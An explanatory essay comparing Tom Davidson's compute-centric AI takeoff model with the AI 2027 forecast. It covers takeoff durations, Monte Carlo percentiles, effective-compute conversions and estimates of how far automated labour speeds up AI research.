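Davidson also assumed that investors and governments would "wake up" to AI's potential once it could automate about 6% of tasks, and would then spend much more on research, chips and training. At first, this spending speeds up progress more than automation does. By a simple calculation in the *Takeoff speeds report*, AI becomes the larger source of growth in software research after automating about a quarter of the tasks involved, or perhaps 35% with a more realistic treatment of bottlenecks. Automation is therefore the main cause of acceleration for most of the stretch from 20% to 100%.

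### Why the estimate went from eight years to twelve and then to three

Davidson reached his median in stages.

| Version | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation with human investment only | 8 years |
| Full model with human investment only | 12 years |
| Full model with AI automation | 5 years |
| Random inputs, with a narrower typical gap | 4 years |
| Random inputs, with research easier to automate than other work | 3 years |

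The first estimate leaves out any help from AI. Davidson described it as how long takeoff would last if companies built the AIs but used them only for demonstrations. Effective compute grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year at first, partly because companies devote a rising share of the world's chips to the largest training run. Once that share can rise no further, growth falls to about 0.4 OOMs a year. Davidson took 0.5 as the average, and at that rate four OOMs take eight years.

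If the extra chips cover one of the four OOMs, the other three take seven and a half years at the slower pace. If the gap were only two OOMs, the extra chips would still cover one, and takeoff would last two or three years, less than half as long.

The full model includes several factors that slow progress, which the simple calculation ignores. A sudden rise in research spending takes years to show up fully in better chips, because progress depends on cumulative research and one year adds little to the total. New chips are also only a small part of the total stock at first. Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work. Improvements also become harder to find as hardware and software approach their limits.

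The compute-centric model takes five years to go from 20% to 100% automation. AI automation makes takeoff about two and a half times as fast, and Davidson found that a much simpler model gives nearly the same speedup. Let *x* be the fraction of the journey remaining, which falls from 1 to 0. Without AI, progress has a constant speed of 1. With AI, its speed is 1/*x*, so it is twice as fast at the halfway point and ten times as fast when a tenth of the journey remains.

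At a constant speed, the last 80% of the journey takes 0.8 units of time. With AI it takes 0.8² / 2 = 0.32 units, which is 2.5 times faster, because the time left is the sum of all the remaining values of *x*. The agreement is partly luck, since nothing in the full model makes the speed exactly 1/*x*. But the calculation shows why automation shortens takeoff by a moderate factor rather than a hundredfold. AI speeds up the end of the journey enormously but the start very little, so the start takes up most of the time.

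The estimates so far used Davidson's best guess for every input. He then ran a Monte Carlo analysis, repeating the simulation many times with randomly chosen inputs. Some combinations contradicted what AI could do at the time. For example, a low training requirement combined with a wide gap would mean that AI could already do a fifth of all cognitive work. Whenever the inputs implied that existing AI could automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, the program kept the training requirement and chose the other inputs again. This reduced the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3 and the median takeoff to about four years.

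The last adjustment shortens the estimate by a year, because AI research might be easier to automate than other work. By the time AI can automate 20% of the economy, it might already have automated 40% of AI research, so progress would be fast from the start of the period from 20% to 100%.

Automation therefore accounts for most of the drop from twelve years to three. The last two years of that drop come from giving weight to other possible input values and ruling out some that the state of AI in 2023 had already contradicted.

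### The range of results

Davidson ran the simulation 10,000 times. For nearly every input, the program drew a value between a conservative and an aggressive figure, with an even chance of landing above or below his best guess. It drew the training requirement from Cotra's distribution, raised by one order of magnitude because AI that can do everything is harder to build than AI that transforms the economy. It also linked some inputs. For instance, spending on software tended to grow quickly in the same runs as spending on hardware.

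| Percentile | Years from 20% to 100% of tasks in the general economy | Years from 20% to 100% of tasks in software and hardware research |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 10th | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 14.6 |
| 99th | 28 | 30.7 |

Research takes longer than the whole economy to go from 20% to 100% automation, even though it is supposed to be easier to automate. This is because AI reaches 20% of research tasks earlier, while progress is still fairly slow. It may have automated most research tasks by the time it reaches 20% of the whole economy.

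Takeoff takes less than a year in roughly one run in seven. In most of these runs, the gap is small and the largest training run uses a tiny share of the world's chips when takeoff begins. A single company could then cross most of the gap by buying more chips. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson imagined a company buying most of a leading chipmaker's output for a year and making its training run 100 times as large. Companies could therefore make such a sudden jump less likely by scaling up earlier, while AI is still weak, though he noted that this might also make dangerous AI arrive sooner.

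Growth accelerates as full automation approaches, which the median of 2.9 years does not show. Ten years before full automation, software efficiency doubles every 2.9 years in the median run, and the world economy doubles every 21. Two years before, software efficiency doubles every 1.2 years and the economy every 2.4. One year before, software efficiency doubles about every ten weeks and the economy every eight months. Davidson thought the simulated economy grew much too fast, because the simulation puts every new AI to work immediately.

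The results also differ slightly between versions of the model. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median takeoff of 3.6 years instead of 2.9, and a median date for full automation of 2045 instead of 2043. Davidson's text in one place puts the 90th percentile at about 11 years, while his tables have 12.5. These differences are tiny compared with the spread in the table, but they are a reason not to rely on the decimal places.

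### The inputs that matter most

To find out which inputs drive the results, Davidson moved each one from its conservative to its aggressive value and left the others alone. He ranked seven as the most important for the speed of takeoff:

1. the training requirement for AI that can perform all cognitive tasks
2. the effective FLOP gap
3. the loss from having many researchers work at the same time
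4. how much software improves for each doubling of research effort
5. how much easier it is to automate AI research than other work
6. how far the tasks AI can't do hold back research
7. how far extra thinking time can replace extra training

The training requirement affects both the size of the gap and how fast AI crosses it. A lower requirement for full automation leaves less room for a wide gap. AI also starts to cross the gap sooner, while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips, so companies can scale up further. With a median requirement of 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP instead of 10<sup>36</sup>, the median takeoff time falls to 1.7 years.

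If the training requirement for full automation is fixed, a wider gap between the requirements for 20% and 100% automation means that AI can do 20% of tasks earlier. Takeoff is slower because the gap is wider, but full automation comes sooner because AI helps with research for longer.

The last item on the list is that companies could get around the training requirement by letting a weaker model think for longer, so that it could do the work of a stronger one. They could do this because there would be far more chips than needed to run the AIs. Davidson cited an OpenAI result in which a model wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem and then picked the best, which improved its score as much as making the model 30 times as large. He thought longer thinking could lower the training needed for full automation by one to three OOMs, and including it brought his best-guess date forward by about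 five years.

The reviewer pointed out a weakness in his ranking. The ranking comes from changing one input at a time while keeping the rest at their best guesses, so it shows how much each input matters only in that scenario. An input that matters little there might matter a great deal when the gap is narrow or the returns to research are high. The reviewer wanted to see the effect of each input averaged over many values of the others, and the effects of changing pairs of inputs together.

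### What the model leaves out

The simulation does not model training data or exercises. According to Open Philanthropy's summary of the report, the supply of good data, unlike compute, does not double every one to three years. Takeoff could be slower than the model predicts if collecting data is slow, or faster if AI can produce its own data quickly.

In the model, firms adopt each AI as soon as it is capable enough, and the workers it replaces move instantly to other tasks. Real firms need time to test a system and reorganise around it. Davidson expected these delays to be short in AI research and chipmaking, where firms don't have to win over wary customers. He also counted a task as automatable only if firms could make the change within a year, which raises the AI capability needed for 20% automation and narrows the gap between 20% and 100%.

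The reviewer doubted that a narrower gap could substitute for a delay. Progress can accelerate without limit only if each improvement contributes to the next one faster than the last did. This is impossible if putting an improvement to use always takes at least three months, however narrow the gap is.

Delays also affect how much warning people get. Davidson measures takeoff by what AI *could* do, so slow adoption might keep its visible effects small long after it passes the 20% mark. He thought the time between AI actually adding $10 trillion a year to the economy and AI being able to kill everyone could be many years shorter than the model implies. AI might even become able to kill everyone before it adds that much to the economy.

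In the model, AI improves smoothly with research effort. Davidson gave about a 6% chance to a large jump near human level, meaning more than ten years of progress at the earlier pace in a single step. The reviewer found sudden progress much more plausible, and "wouldn't be shocked" if a new trick led to full automation within a few years. The reviewer's example was chain of thought, where a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. That looked like a new kind of ability, whereas software progress in the model can only reduce the FLOP needed for the same ability.

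Even ordinary algorithmic progress may not fit the formula, because multiplying software by hardware implies that a better algorithm gives the same advantage at every scale. The reviewer cited a comparison between transformers, the design behind modern language models, and an older design called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. If this pattern continued from runs of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP up to 10<sup>36</sup>, the formula would understate the benefit of that one invention by a factor of about 150. Correcting for this would bring full automation closer and speed up takeoff, but one comparison over a small range is weak evidence about training runs a trillion times as large.

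Davidson assumed that spending on AI grows at one rate before companies and governments "wake up" and at another afterward, without modeling why they spend. He called these assumptions "hacky". A reviewer suggested testing the model by starting it in 2012 and comparing its predictions with what happened over the next decade, but acknowledged that Davidson had probably fitted some of the inputs to those years.

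To allow for these omissions, Davidson raised the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year by about ten percentage points, mostly because of possible jumps, and made takeoff about 30% longer in general because of delays and data gathering. For the general economy, the two changes nearly cancelled at the median, which stayed at three years, but they widened the range on both sides, with a 20% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 20% chance of more than ten. For software and hardware research, his median rose to five years, with a 10% chance of less than one year and a 10% chance of more than 25. He did not allow for an unusually large effort to slow down, such as a company holding back an AI for more than six months because it might be dangerous.

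## The distance each forecast has to cover

The period Davidson forecasts ends roughly where the fastest stages of AI 2027 begin. Only Kokotajlo and Lifland's first step, from the superhuman coder (SC) to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), clearly overlaps with that period, because it is the last part of automating research.

| Stretch | Compute-centric model | AI 2027 takeoff forecast |
|---|---|---|
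| 20% of cognitive tasks to automated coding | Most of the 2.9-year median | Before the clock starts |
| Automated coding to automated research | The last part of the 2.9 years | 0.3 years |
| Automated research to superintelligence | Less than a year, in Davidson's judgement | 9 months (July 2027 to April 2028) |

The match is imperfect because a SAR completes the automation of AI research, while Davidson's main interval ends when AI can do every cognitive task in the economy, which may come somewhat later. An AI that outdoes every AI researcher could still be worse than a good family doctor at diagnosis. Kokotajlo and Lifland had no milestone for AI that merely matches people at everything. The AI Futures Project added one to its December 2025 model, an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and listed it between the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and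 artificial superintelligence (ASI). If Davidson's endpoint belongs there, his interval also overlaps with AI 2027's step from SAR to SIAR, which takes only about four months at AI 2027's pace.

### Davidson's forecast for after full automation

Kokotajlo and Lifland noted that Davidson did not design his simulation for the period after full automation. But Open Philanthropy's summary of his report gives his reasons for expecting superintelligence in less than a year, unless people deliberately slowed AI down.

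Davidson's main reason was the speed of software progress. Human researchers were already doubling software efficiency about once a year. By the time a company trained an AI that could do everything, it would have enough chips to run a huge number of copies, which would raise the labour going into software research more than tenfold. The copies would need no sleep, might think much faster than people, and would be superhuman at some parts of the work. He concluded that the first doubling of software efficiency after that point would take a month or less.

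Ten times the labour would cut the doubling time from a year to about five weeks only if progress rose in proportion to labour. In Davidson's model it rises by less, because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to share chips for experiments. He also started from a faster pace in this estimate than in his simulation, where he cautiously assumed that software for training human-level AI had been doubling every two and a half years. A tenfold speed-up from that slower pace would give a doubling every three months. But labour could grow by far more than ten times if there were enough chips to run trillions of AI copies.

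The simulated rates make a doubling time of a month look less strange. One year before full automation, software efficiency doubles every 0.2 years at the median, and FLOP per dollar doubles every 0.3 years. If both rates held for the next year, software would improve 32-fold and a dollar would buy ten times as many FLOP. Together, these gains would multiply effective compute by about 320, or 2.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs), before any increase in spending. The real total for the year would be higher, since both rates are still rising. The figure is only a guide, because Davidson took each median separately and the two may not appear together in any single run.

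He also expected the chip supply to be growing quickly by then. Years before full automation, AI would be helping to design chips, get more output from existing factories and build new ones faster.

Davidson expected superintelligence within a year of AI reaching human level, even though he listed several things that could slow progress. By then, the remaining improvements to software and hardware might be much harder to find. Progress might have to wait for expensive experiments, laboratory work on new chips or training runs that last months. Firms might also have been so slow to use earlier AIs that those AIs had contributed little to chip production.

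The forecasts give nearly the same length for this last stretch, but they differ on how AI gets through it. In Davidson's final year, the stock of chips grows rapidly, while Kokotajlo and Lifland kept training compute fixed and still got from SAR to ASI in nine months. Adding Davidson's final year to his earlier three gives a little under four years from AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks to superintelligence, and AI 2027 covers only the end of that period.

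### How long the last fifth takes

Davidson's toy model, in which progress has a speed of 1/*x* when a share *x* of the tasks is left, also shows how much the length of a takeoff depends on its starting point. The time remaining is proportional to the square of the share left, so going from 80% to 100% takes a sixteenth as long as going from 20% to 100%. If the longer stretch takes three years, the times are as follows.

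| Share of tasks automated | Time taken |
|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | 15.8 months |
| 40% to 60% | 11.3 months |
| 60% to 80% | 6.8 months |
| 80% to 100% | 2.3 months |

Two forecasters could agree about everything that happens and still report takeoffs of three years and ten weeks, because one measures from 20% automation and the other from 80%.

These figures are illustrative. The toy model spaces the tasks evenly, but the final ones could be the hardest. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 30% chance that automating the rest of research would require a scientific advance, in which case the last fifth might take much longer than ten weeks. The speed in the toy model also becomes infinite at the end, but capping it at 25, AI 2027's multiplier for the SAR, adds less than three days.

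Kokotajlo and Lifland's median for AI 2027's first step, from SC to SAR, is 0.3 years. In the toy model, the last quarter of the tasks takes that long. On the clock for research tasks, which has a median of 4.3 years from 20% to 100%, 0.3 years covers the last fifth. The two forecasts therefore agree about the overlapping stretch if an AI that has mastered coding has only a fifth or a quarter of research left to learn. If it has half left, the toy model gives 14 months, nearly four times AI 2027's figure. Neither forecast includes an estimate of how much would be left.

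### Ten years of progress in thirteen months

Davidson measured his gap in orders of magnitude of effective compute, while Kokotajlo and Lifland measured theirs in years of human research and wrote that they had not mainly been thinking in orders of magnitude. Davidson and Tom Houlden later converted AI 2027's forecast into effective compute in a footnote to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

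They measured ability by rank. Going from the 1,000th best researcher in the world to the 100th best is a tenfold improvement, or one OOM of rank. To extend the scale beyond the best person alive, imagine choosing the best researcher from ten Earths instead of one. That person would be one OOM above the best researcher on ours. The conversion has six steps:

1. The superhuman coder is roughly as useful as an AI that matches the average researcher at a leading AI company, with the same advantages in speed and numbers. It codes better than that AI but may have slightly worse ideas.
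2. The median researcher at such a company is about the 1,000th best in the world, so the best is 3 OOMs of rank above the median.
3. The average researcher is better than the median one, so the SC is only about 2 OOMs of rank below the best.
4. The SIAR is above the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median, which is 6 OOMs. The distance from SC to SIAR is therefore 8 OOMs of rank.
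5. Each OOM of effective compute improves an AI's rank about 20-fold, or 1.3 OOMs. An improvement of 8 OOMs in rank takes about 6 OOMs of effective compute.
6. The effective compute used to train AI has recently grown about tenfold a year, so 6 OOMs are worth about six years of progress.

AI 2027 has the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) arriving eight months after the superhuman coder (SC). Davidson and Houlden supposed that superintelligence was another four years of progress beyond the SIAR, which AI 2027 covers in five months. Together, the two steps make ten years of progress, or about 10 orders of magnitude (OOMs), in thirteen months. Davidson and Houlden's model gives roughly a 20% chance of faster progress than that.

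The ten years of progress and the 118 years of human research in AI 2027 are in different units. In a year of recent progress, companies bought more chips and hired more researchers. Davidson and Houlden credited software with half of that progress, so achieving ten years of it through software alone would take the field twenty years at the recent pace. The 118 years are for Kokotajlo and Lifland's imaginary human team, which gets no new chips or colleagues and has to keep working after the easy ideas run out.

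### How far to trust the conversion

The exchange rate in the fifth step comes from *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a Redwood Research post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who described it as "more speculative and confusing than my typical posts". He estimated that each OOM of effective compute gives three times as many copies of an AI and makes each copy 1.25 times as fast, on top of the 20-fold improvement in rank. Six OOMs would therefore give about 700 times as many copies, each nearly four times as fast. Davidson and Houlden pictured this as a change from 30,000 AIs as capable as top experts, thinking 30 times as fast as people, to 30 million superintelligent researchers thinking 120 times as fast.

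AI 2027 requires less than that. Its SIAR has to be much better than a SAR, but it doesn't have to be faster or more numerous. A company that put all of its software progress into making its AIs more capable should therefore reach the SIAR with less than 6 OOMs of progress. It is hard to say how much less, because Greenblatt expected diminishing returns to improving only one of capability, speed and numbers.

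The last four years of progress are even less certain, because Davidson and Houlden introduced them with an "if" and gave no calculation. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate this distance at 1.5 times the jump from SAR to SIAR. That jump is 6 OOMs of rank, or about 4.6 OOMs of effective compute, so the distance would be about 7 OOMs instead of 4. The total from SC to ASI would then be 13 OOMs.

Greenblatt preferred to measure ability in standard deviations (SDs) from the median of a profession. In a field of two million people, someone one SD above the median ranks about 300,000th, and someone five SDs above would be slightly better than anyone in the field. He thought rank underestimated progress beyond the human range. For example, he guessed that the best Go program anyone could now build would be only 3 to 8 OOMs of progress beyond the human champion, but would easily beat the best player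 from a billion Earths.

The AI Futures Project has since defined the SIAR in SDs, which makes the conversion easier to redo. Greenblatt put the median researcher at an AI company 1.5 SDs above the middle of the field and the best few at 4.5, a gap of 3 SDs. Suppose the SC still has to gain two of those three SDs, in line with the third step above. It then needs 8 SDs to become a SIAR and another 9 SDs, or 1.5 jumps of 6 SDs each, to become superintelligent. The effective compute required depends on how many SDs each OOM adds.

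| SDs gained per OOM | Evidence | SC to SIAR | SIAR to ASI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Greenblatt's best guess, mainly from AI test scores | 6.7 OOMs | 7.5 OOMs | 14 OOMs |
| 3 | Brain size, if a model 10 times as large needs 100 times the training compute | 2.7 OOMs | 3 OOMs | 5.7 OOMs |
| 6 | Brain size, if it needs only 10 times the training compute | 1.3 OOMs | 1.5 OOMs | 2.8 OOMs |

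Greenblatt trusted the test scores most. GPT-4 had perhaps 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-3.5 and scored about one SD higher on exams designed for people, though the improvement ranged from half an SD on the SAT to nearly two in calculus. OpenAI's later models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each scored about one SD higher than the one before in programming contests and on a mathematics exam. He got a higher estimate, 2 to 4 SDs per OOM, from the training of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, but doubted that a single training run was a fair comparison.

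AI 2027's distance ranges from 2.8 to 14 OOMs depending on the evidence, and Davidson's estimate of the gap between 20% and 100% automation varies in the same way. He got about 5 OOMs from the performance of language models, 2 from brain size on the assumption in the table's second row, and 1 on the assumption in the third. AI 2027's distance is nearly three times Davidson's in each case, although its lowest value, 2.8 OOMs, is below his best guess of 4. If the last step takes only 0.3 of a jump, the low end of Kokotajlo and Lifland's range, AI 2027's distance is still more than one and a half times Davidson's.

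A smaller requirement therefore can't explain why AI 2027 predicts such a fast takeoff after automation. Its AIs improve more than Davidson's do between 20% and 100% automation, in about a third of the time and through software alone. Davidson's largest training run also benefits from cheaper chips and bigger budgets.

It is harder to say how far Davidson thought AI would have to go *after* full automation, because he predicted only how long it would take. Kokotajlo and Lifland reported that when software progress accelerates on fixed chips in his analysis, it adds 2 to 3 OOMs at the median before it fades. The conversion from rank puts that at less than half of the way from SC to SIAR. Either the growing supply of chips accounts for much of the progress in Davidson's final year, or his superintelligence is much weaker than AI 2027's. Greenblatt's median for the first year after AI takes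 over AI research was about 6 OOMs, which is faster than Davidson's software progress but much slower than AI 2027's.

All of these conversions place AI on a single scale of ability. Davidson once tried a takeoff model that did the same, and it estimated a takeoff of half a year to two years. He gave it less weight than his main model because AI will probably surpass people at some tasks long before others, which lengthens the period between partial and full automation. This objection is weaker after the SAR, because an AI that can do a researcher's whole job has no weaknesses in research for people to cover. It applies again to the final step, where an AI that excels at research has to excel at everything else.

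Greenblatt also suggested a way to avoid effective compute altogether. Forecasters could measure how many years of ordinary progress AI took to go from the level of a company's median researcher to that of its best, and assume that the next gaps of that size take equally long. The SIAR is two such gaps above the best researcher, so it would be four more years away if the first gap took two years, and six if it took three. These figures are close to the 4.6 years that the conversion from rank gives for SAR to SIAR. The method can't provide much evidence until AI has passed the best researchers, but then it would be better evidence than any exam.

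### What an early date implies

AI 2027's forecast assumes that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, an assumption Davidson did not make. In Davidson's framework, AI that arrives this early probably took much less compute to train than he expected, and a lower compute requirement makes takeoff faster.

Suppose 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP were enough for full automation. If Davidson was right to doubt that 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would automate even 20% of tasks, going from 20% to 100% could take no more than ten times as many FLOP, and companies could get most of that increase by using more chips in the largest training run.

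Some people thought Davidson's requirements were too high, so he reran his model with a median of about 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP. Open Philanthropy published the full results.

| Percentile | Economy, 10<sup>36</sup> | Economy, 10<sup>31</sup> | AI research, 10<sup>36</sup> | AI research, 10<sup>31</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 years | 0.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.7 years |
| 50th | 2.9 years | 1.7 years | 4.3 years | 3.7 years |
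| 90th | 12.5 years | 6.1 years | 14.6 years | 9.1 years |

For the economy as a whole, assuming lower requirements reduces the median enough to remove more than half of the difference between Davidson's headline figure and AI 2027's one year. The times for AI research change less: many of the slowest takeoffs are ruled out, but the fastest tenth of runs are no faster than before. AI 2027's first step is about automating research, and lower requirements do little to shorten Davidson's estimate for that.

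The rerun's median date for full automation is late 2033, still later than AI 2027's, and only a tenth of its runs reach full automation by 2027. Takeoff in those runs is probably shorter than 1.7 years, but Davidson did not report them separately.

An early date could reflect fast progress rather than low requirements. The AI Futures Project noted that both computing power and algorithms had improved faster than Davidson expected. With updated figures, his model puts the median date for human-level AI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. If AI arrives early because progress was fast, the gap between 20% and 100% could still be as wide as Davidson first thought.

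In the group's own model, early dates also tend to come with fast takeoffs. In 17% of its runs, AI research accelerates at least as sharply after full automation as it did with AI 2027's median inputs. That share is 35% among runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. Part of the increase comes from inputs that make automation more useful both before and after the superhuman coder arrives. Another part comes from an assumption, because the group chose to link how fast AI improves at coding with how fast it improves at choosing experiments.

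Greenblatt had a simpler argument for expecting the same link. If AI reaches full research automation soon, it must have been improving quickly beforehand, so a forecaster who extrapolates from that progress will expect it to stay fast afterwards. Kokotajlo is not convinced. He pointed out that if the crucial advance comes late, companies will have built up vast amounts of computing power by then. The first AI to make the advance would probably also use that power inefficiently, leaving many easy improvements to find. Takeoff could then be extremely fast, so later automation might instead go with faster takeoff.

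The early date has held up fairly well. In a mid-2026 review, the AI Futures Project judged that AI had been progressing at 70 to 90% of the pace in AI 2027. At 75% of that pace, AI would fully automate coding in mid-2027. That makes Davidson's results for low requirements and early dates more relevant than they were in 2023, when he treated them as a variation on his main forecast.

Low training requirements could also slow takeoff. After training an AI, a company can use the same chips to run copies of it, so if training takes little compute, the company may own too few chips to run enough AI workers. Davidson thought this could prevent a large speed-up of research if full automation took less than 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP.

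Davidson's other figures show why the threshold is about there. If each copy takes the same compute to run, his ten trillion copies at 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP become 100 million at 10<sup>31</sup> and only 100,000 at 10<sup>28</sup>. He put the number of people working on software for the most advanced AI in the tens of thousands, so 100,000 copies would multiply the workforce by perhaps two to ten, short of the more than tenfold increase in his argument. An AI that takes less compute to train would probably also take less to run, so the shortage would be less severe than this calculation implies.

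The shortage also looks smaller for a single company. Davidson and Houlden considered an AI trained with 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, counting physical computation rather than its 2020 equivalent, and assumed that it works as efficiently as a human brain. The chips that trained it could then do the work of a million people, enough to replace each of a company's 1,000 researchers with 30 copies of the AI working 30 times as fast.

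Kokotajlo and Lifland expected their fictional company to have the equivalent of ten million H100s, a common AI chip, in 2027. They calculated that 5% of these could run 200,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which would do the work of 50,000 of the best human researchers sped up 30 times. Their milestones include these numbers, so an AI that could do all the coding but was too expensive to run on that scale would not count as a superhuman coder. A shortage of chips would therefore delay the start of AI 2027's takeoff rather than slow it.

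## How much automated labour speeds up research

AI 2027 predicts that AI will improve more than in Davidson's forecast, in less time and without new chips, which requires automated researchers to speed up the work enormously. A company that gets 10,000 AI workers overnight won't do 10,000 times as much research, because people still have to do whatever the AI can't, and every experiment needs chips. Davidson estimated the speedup with a formula from growth economics. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated it separately for each milestone, using small surveys and their own judgement.

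### Davidson's formula for partial automation

Davidson's simulation treats research as many tasks that substitute poorly for one another. If AI takes over a share x of them and people move to the rest, each remaining task gets 1/(1 − x) times as much human work. If AI keeps up on its own tasks, total output rises by the same factor. AI can also do more than keep up, because it is easy to copy, and the extra work makes up for some of the shortage of human work on the other tasks. For example, a thousand AI programmers can test an experiment so thoroughly that the person who designed it rarely has to repeat it.

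The size of this extra gain depends on rho, a number that measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At rho = 1 the tasks are perfect substitutes. At very negative values, extra work on one task is useless unless the others keep up. Davidson's best guess was −0.5. Open Philanthropy's summary of his report gives a lower limit, for AI that only keeps pace with people, and an upper limit, for AI that does unlimited work on its own tasks:

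lower limit = 1 / (1 − x)

upper limit = 1 / (1 − x)<sup>1 − 1/rho</sup>

With rho at −0.5, the exponent in the upper limit is 3.

| Share of tasks automated | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

When 50% of tasks are automated, people do twice as much of each remaining task, which doubles output. Unlimited AI work on the automated half multiplies output by another four, to eight times its original level. Much of that gain takes only a limited amount of AI work. If AI did ten times as much of each automated task as people do of each remaining one, output would reach 4.6 times its original level, and a hundred times as much would raise it to only 6.6 times.

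These are immediate effects. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Davidson warned that the formula could greatly overestimate the pace if AI takes a long time to get from 20% to 100%. His simulation accounts for this separately.

The formula gives an infinite speed-up at 100% automation, but in Davidson's simulation, equipment or experiment compute still has to do a fixed share of the work. His "wild guess" was that unlimited AI workers with no extra equipment would speed up hardware research about 100-fold but raise GDP only about sixfold.

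By the same formula, the fivefold speed-up that AI 2027 expects from a superhuman coder (SC) requires AI to have automated between 42% and 80% of research tasks. Writing code and running experiments could plausibly make up that much of the job, so the two forecasts roughly agree about the SC. The match is inexact because Davidson also makes a deduction for researchers who duplicate each other's work. The forecasts differ more after full automation, when AI 2027's multiplier keeps rising, from 25 to 2,000.

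### Where the multiplier of 5 comes from

Kokotajlo and Lifland split research into choosing experiments and carrying them out. Given the speed of the superhuman coder (SC) and the number of copies running, they supposed coding would go about 100 times faster. Experiments would still take as long to run, and people would still have to discuss the results and decide what to try next. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore asked what a company would do differently if writing code took almost no time.

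| Change | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Give most of the chips to the most urgent project | 1.5 to 3 |
| Run smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 |
| Waste less compute on bugs and failed runs | 1.2 to 2 |
| Test more things in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Blind spots that all the copies share | 0.8 to 1 |

The top row describes a change in how companies divide their chips among teams. A team that has 20% of the chips might go only 1.5 times as fast with all of them, because they would sit idle while the team wrote its next experiment. If AI writes the experiment in minutes, the same team could go about five times as fast, so it makes sense to let one project use all the chips for a while.

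Multiplying the estimates gives a speedup of 5.8 times, with a 90% range of 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 5, which they called "just a guess". They left out any help the superhuman coder (SC) might give with choosing experiments, which would raise the figure, but the same method gave an implausibly high figure for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR).

Nearly all of these gains come from using the same chips more efficiently, and there is a limit to how much extra coding labour can help with that. In the AXRP interview, Lifland recalled that the group's newer model limits the speed-up from unlimited coding labour to about 15 times if nobody gets better at choosing experiments, which is well above the multiplier of 5.

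### Three estimates behind the multiplier of 25

| Method | Estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply separate speed-ups | 417 | 130 to 1,900 |
| Combine survey answers about parts of the scenario | 26 | 8 to 139 |
| Adjust survey answers about the whole scenario | 24 | 5 to 112 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland got their estimate of 417 by extending the list of factors they had used for the superhuman coder (SC). They added a factor of 2 to 8 for the extra thought that so many researchers could give each experiment, and another of 1.5 to 5 for the higher quality of that thought. They set the result aside because it "feels too high".

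The estimate of 26 starts with a company whose researchers all work 30 times as fast. An hour's work now takes them two minutes, so they have a thirtieth as much compute to do it with. In an informal Slack poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that a tenth of the compute would slow progress to 60% of its current pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because research at the leading companies uses more compute, and calculated that a thirtieth of the compute would slow progress to 22%. Multiplying the 30-fold speedup by 22% gives an overall speedup of about 7.

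Their formula actually gives 26%, which would make the speed-up nearly 8, but the choice of 40% matters much more. The poll's median of 60% would give 14, and its lowest answer, 20%, would give about 3. Lifland thought the 7 should be about 10 because AIs don't sleep, but Kokotajlo preferred to leave it at 7. They also cited a Twitter poll with 185 responses, but it asked about having ten times *more* compute. A quarter of respondents expected to go less than 20% faster, and over a third expected to go more than twice as fast.

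Three adjustments raise the speedup from 7 to 26. Having 30 times as many researchers triples the speed, a figure Kokotajlo and Lifland reached by brainstorming what the extra workers could do. Making every researcher as good as the company's best multiplies the speed by another 2.5. Shared blind spots then cut it roughly in half.

AI 2027 takes the 2.5 from a survey its authors ran between November 2024 and March 2025. They asked eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind to compare two versions of their company, one where everyone was as good as its best researcher and one where everyone was only as good as the median. The median answer was that research would go 6.25 times as fast in the first version. Real companies are somewhere in between, so AI 2027 uses the square root of 6.25.

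Kokotajlo and Lifland based the estimate of 24 on another group's March 2024 survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The survey described nearly the whole scenario, in which each person at the company would have 30 AI copies working 30 times as fast, while compute kept growing as usual. The answers for the overall pace of AI progress ranged from about 1.5 to 20 times the current pace, with a geometric mean of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this mean, because software accounts for only about half of current progress, and multiplied the result by the same 2.5.

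The agreement between 26 and 24 is weaker evidence than it seems, because both use the answers of the same eight friends and rely on people imagining a workplace nobody has seen. The five employees also estimated the separate effects of better debugging, smaller experiments and so on. Those estimates multiply to about 14, nearly three times their direct answer. People seem to overestimate the total when they break it into parts, perhaps because they count the same chip savings more than once. That is a good reason to reject 417, but the SC's multiplier of 5 comes from the same kind of calculation.

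Still, 25 is a fairly cautious figure for the SAR. The company would have 30 times as many researchers, each working 30 times as fast, which is 900 times as much labour, and every one would be as good as the company's best. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that all this would make progress only 25 times as fast, so they had already allowed for a severe shortage of chips.

### From 25 to 2,000

The superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) differs from the SAR only in skill, by twice the gap between a company's median and best researchers. In the survey of eight, that gap was estimated to multiply the pace of progress by 6.25 overall, and by 3.25 through research taste alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland used 3.25 because AI would already be doing the engineering by then. Applying it twice gives 3.25², or about 10, which raises the speedup from 25 for the SAR to 250 for the SIAR.

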